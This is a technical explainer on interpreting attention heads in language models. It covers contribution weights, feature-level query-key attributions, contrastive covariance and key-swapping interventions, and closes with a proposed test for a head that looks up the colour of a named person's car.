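Suppose a head attends from a question about Ben's car to the word "green". Its key at "green" might encode Ben's name, the second place in the list, or only that the word is a colour. The attention weights could be the same in all three cases. Other kinds of evidence, listed in the table from weakest to strongest, can distinguish these cases.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
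|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Where the head attends | Why it attends there, and whether the content matters |
| Decomposition of the score | Which features of the query and key add to the score | Whether attention would move without them |
| Intervention on keys or queries | Whether a feature causes the attention | Whether the same holds in other texts |
| Predicted change in behaviour on controlled inputs | Whether the explanation holds for new cases | Which head is responsible, unless an intervention has shown it |

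A model's behaviour can show that it performs a lookup without showing how. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a small model that reads one addressed cell of a memory. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for any other cell. Yet with a large memory, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the addressed cell for most addresses. Restoring activations from an unaltered run, one layer and position at a time, showed that the bit moved towards the output over several layers.

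### Attention weight and information moved

A head's output depends on its values as well as its weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each position contributes to the output:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(\tilde v_j,\, o_i)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the matrix $W_O$ has mapped it back to full size, and $o_i$ is the output. The contributions add up to 1, and a value that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In the earlier example, Ben's key and an attention sink each get a weight of 0.49, but Ben's value contributes 0.98 and the sink contributes nothing because its value is zero.

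In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure by deleting the values of the tokens it ranked highest or lowest. Contributions were the best guide to which tokens the predictions depended on, and raw attention weights were the worst. The main comparison excluded attention sinks.

The same attention pattern can carry much content in one model and little in another. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process images and text. In some of them, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution left the vector's direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of at least 0.98. In Gemma-4, removing the most attended image tokens changed the direction considerably, with cosines between 0.02 and 0.67.

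### Splitting the score into features

If a query and a key are both sums of parts, their dot product is the sum of the dot products between their parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

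Let $u_f$ be the direction of feature f, $\alpha_f$ its strength at the query's position, and $\beta_g$ the strength of feature g at the key's position. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f,g}\alpha_f\,\beta_g\,(W_Q u_f)\cdot(W_K u_g)\;+\;\text{bias and error terms}$$

The bias is a constant vector in the autoencoder, and the error is the part of the residual vector that the features don't reconstruct. Each term in the sum is a QK attribution, the amount that one query-side feature and one key-side feature together add to the score.

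In one case study, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally" as the next word. The heads that retrieved the name gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only in the computation of these heads' scores, so the values stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is much stronger evidence than the attributions alone, because it shows that the lookup needed the feature in the keys.

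A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" showed that one head can match queries to keys on several features at once. When the text ended with "Aunt Mary", the query's "Mary" feature matched a key feature for the token after "Mary". The aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also matched. The query-side bias favoured names in general, which acts as a prior over keys.

The method explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of the competing keys. A feature that every key shares could have the largest attribution and still have no effect on the weights, because it cancels in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can also list the attributions for competing positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. In another case study, error terms hid where a feature came from.

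Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for this competition in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++. It splits a residual vector into the contribution of each earlier component, then splits each contribution along the singular directions of the head's combined query-key matrix, which come in pairs, one for the query and one for the key. ACC++ ranks the resulting pieces by their effect on the softmax weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. It needs only one run of the model and no trained autoencoder.

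Some evidence suggests that singular directions correspond to meaningful features, though they need not. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model, a few of these directions accounted for the attention only when a relevant pair of features was present.

Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to sentences in which Jack and Kelly go somewhere and Jack then gives something to Kelly, whose name the model has to predict. When the right name came second, as it does here, one head in GPT-2 small found it mainly through a signal for the second item in a pair, but when the right name came first, the same head used more general cues about sentence structure. A claim about what a head's keys encode may therefore hold only for certain kinds of sentence.

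A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions were significantly better than chance at identifying the contexts where the signal was strong, but in Gemma-2 2B only 31% were. The choice of threshold is also heuristic.

### Contrastive covariance

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from a suspected feature and finds the directions in which a head's queries and keys encode it. For example, the feature might be a fact's place in a list. Each query is then paired with a key $k^+$ whose place matches and a key $k^-$ whose place doesn't. Everything else about the two keys should be the same, or vary in the same way across samples.

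The next step multiplies every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of each key, averages these products over many samples, and subtracts one table of averages from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

Whatever doesn't depend on the match contributes equally to both averages and cancels, including any vector that all the keys share.

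For a small example, let queries and keys have two coordinates, one for place and one for name, each randomly +1 or −1. If the places match and the names are unrelated, the average product of the two place coordinates is 1 and all the others are 0. If the places are opposite, it is −1. The difference is

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

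and only the place coordinates remain. In a real head, the feature can lie along any direction, so the last step is a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The number of singular values needed for 99% of their squared total estimates how many dimensions the feature uses. The corresponding columns of U and V give its directions in the queries and in the keys.

A toy task tested whether this method finds the right directions. Each of 16 items contained two codes and one of ten labels, and a single trained head had to find the item with the requested codes. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both codes as long as the head dimension was large enough to hold both. When it was too small, the head compressed the codes into overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

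To test whether the head uses these directions, one can exchange the feature between two keys and leave the rest of each key alone. With $P = VV^{\top}$, where V contains only the feature's directions,

$$k_i' = k_i + P\,(k_j-k_i), \qquad k_j' = k_j + P\,(k_i-k_j)$$

In the toy model, swapping both codes moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

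The same analysis worked in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Some of their heads select the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Five categories, with one direction each, gave a five-dimensional subspace. Exchanging the keys' components in this subspace moved part of the attention to items from another category.

For lists that say which object is in which box, an object's position in the list usually took up two or three dimensions and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either feature alone moved some of the attention, but less than swapping both. The experiments measured where attention went rather than whether the models' answers changed, and the method can find only features that someone has thought to test.

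### Checking the explanation on other texts

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head across a large, varied collection of texts. Earlier work had identified one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as measuring line width. In the wider collection, that head also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

In examples containing years, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986. Attributions for individual examples had not revealed this limit.

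Controlled sentences also helped test a head that often attended between places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The geometry of the queries and keys explains this result. After subtracting the mean query and the mean key, a country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the query and key matrices had reversed the sign. Looking only at cosines in the residual stream would have suggested the opposite of what the head does.

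A key can also encode information that the word at its position doesn't reveal. In a text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia, with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. But many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, so Luger and colleagues think it is only part of what the head does.

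### A test for one head

These methods suggest a test for the head that finds the colour of Ben's car. It should use many texts with different names, colours and orders, and estimate the features' directions on separate texts. It should change only the keys, so that any change in the answer comes from attention. The lookback interventions exchanged addresses and payloads together, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. For now, we assume that the model doesn't use rotary encoding.

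The first step is to centre the keys by subtracting their mean, which should leave every attention weight unchanged. Centring n equally spaced keys always gives cosines of −1/(n−1) between them, or −0.5 for the three keys Ann, Ben and Cleo, so negative cosines after centring don't show that training pushed the keys apart.

The next step makes the keys for the candidate colours equally long, measured from their mean $\bar k$:

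$$k_j' = \bar k + r\,\frac{k_j-\bar k}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert}$$

where r is the root-mean-square distance from the mean. Rescaling the original keys instead would also change how much of the shared vector each one contains, which could alter the scores for reasons unrelated to the match. The keys of attention sinks should stay as they are, because they are often unusually short and stretching them could greatly increase their scores.

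The last step exchanges keys or parts of keys. Exchanging two whole keys exchanges their scores exactly, so it shows how much this head can affect the answer. Exchanging only a suspected feature has a smaller effect. If the right key leads another by a gap g, and the feature accounts for $g_P$ of that gap, the new gap is

$$g' = g - 2\,g_P$$

When two keys exchange a feature, the lower-scoring key overtakes the other only if that feature accounts for more than half the gap between their scores. Suppose the gap is 4, with place contributing 1.5 and name 2.5. Exchanging the places leaves a gap of 1, exchanging the names gives −1, and exchanging both gives −4. This may be why exchanging a single feature moved only part of the attention in Llama and Qwen. If the gap were 12, exchanging a feature that contributes 4 could leave the attention weights almost unchanged, so the test should record scores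 as well as weights.

Exchanging place and name between the same two keys would move attention in the same direction, so it couldn't show which one matters more. A better test exchanges the places of Ann and Ben but the names of Ben and Cleo. The key at "red" then has Ben's place, the key at "blue" has his name, and the key at "green" has neither. The possible results and their meanings can be written down in advance:

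| Change to the keys | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Centre them | Any weight changes | The procedure contains an error |
| Equalise their lengths | "Green" still scores highest | Angles are enough for this lookup |
| Equalise their lengths | Another colour scores highest | The lookup depended on differences in length |
| Exchange Ann's and Ben's whole keys | Attention moves but the answer doesn't change | This head doesn't determine the answer alone |
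| Exchange places and names as above | "Red" scores highest | Place contributes most to the match |
| Exchange places and names as above | "Blue" scores highest | Name contributes most |
| Exchange places and names as above | "Green" scores highest | Something else contributes most |
| Exchange random directions of the same number | The effect is just as large | The result isn't specific to the suspected feature |

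The explanation that fits best should then predict what happens when the text changes. If the name matters most, adding a second Ben with a red car should split the attention between "green" and "red". The test should also vary the list's length and the distance to the question, in case the rule has limits like the one at 1986.

### Rotary encoding and compensating heads

With rotary encoding, the score depends on the distance between the query and the key:

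$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;(W_Q x_i)^{\top} R_{j-i}\,(W_K x_j)$$

where R is the rotation for that distance. If one pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, a match that adds 1 to the dot product at distance zero adds −0.99 at a distance of three tokens. Two keys with the same content can therefore have a low cosine just because they are at different positions, and averaging keys over many positions can blur an address.

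Centring and equalising should therefore use the rotated keys, because those enter the dot product. Features estimated from unrotated keys should be swapped before the rotation, and each key then rotated for its own position. In that case, the simple formula for the new gap no longer holds exactly. The results are also easier to compare if the facts are at the same positions in every text.

A lookup may also involve several heads. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Later heads had apparently compensated by attending to the name when the altered ones stopped. A head may therefore normally take part in the lookup even if changing its keys alone doesn't affect the answer.

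Preliminary evidence suggests that heads also share features. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified replacements for attention layers and compared features that could use several heads with features restricted to one. The restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simple parts, and the parts in its attention layers typically spanned several heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect that features can be spread across heads, but say they have no confirmed example from a real large language model.

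It is therefore worth repeating the exchange in all the heads that carry the colour to the answer, both with the other heads' attention frozen and with it free to change. If the answer changes only when the other heads are frozen, those heads probably compensate when they are free to. If the answer changes only when several heads are altered together, the lookup doesn't depend on any one of them alone.
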